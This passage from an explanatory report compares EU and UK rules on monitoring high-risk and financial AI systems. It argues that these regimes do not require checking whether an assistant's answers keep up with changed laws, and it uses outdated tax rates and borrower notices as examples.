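The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

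EU device law already requires medical device makers to monitor their products after sale, and the AI Act lets them add its requirements to their existing plans. Similarly, a bank that uses a high-risk system can meet its monitoring duty under the Act by following the EU's rules on the internal governance of financial institutions.

Under the Act, a language model used to assess loan applicants could be high-risk, but a chatbot that explains tax rates or a bank's fees is not on the list of high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mostly about documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks.

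### The United Kingdom

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out principles for model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. Unlike the American guidance, the statement does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model allows for output that is not a number. A language model could therefore count as one, and the PRA would then expect the bank to monitor it.

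Regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require medical device manufacturers to collect and review information on how their devices perform after sale, and to report serious incidents. Financial firms must ensure that what they tell customers is clear, fair and not misleading. This requirement applies to an outdated tax rate whether it comes from a firm's chatbot or a leaflet.

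### Checking performance and checking content

None of these regimes appears to require an organisation to test whether its system applies each new guideline or law. The monitoring duties mainly concern measured performance, which may not fall when a rule changes, as the hypertension example showed.

The OCC's warning about product terms comes closest to a check on what the assistant says, because someone has to compare its statement with the correct fee. But the warning is only a suggestion to examiners and banks, and they would be comparing the statement with the bank's own terms rather than with the law.

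Laws against misleading customers are binding and cover stale answers, though not by name. They make a bank responsible for the result but let it choose whether to test answers against changed rules or wait for complaints, which may not come if customers have no reason to doubt the answer.

An assistant for a bank's own staff may receive even less scrutiny. In its example, the OCC treats internal drafting as a use with limited consequences, which is reasonable if a person checks each draft. But if a compliance officer asks the assistant about a notice the bank must send to borrowers and puts an outdated answer into the bank's written procedures, the error will affect every borrower who receives the notice.
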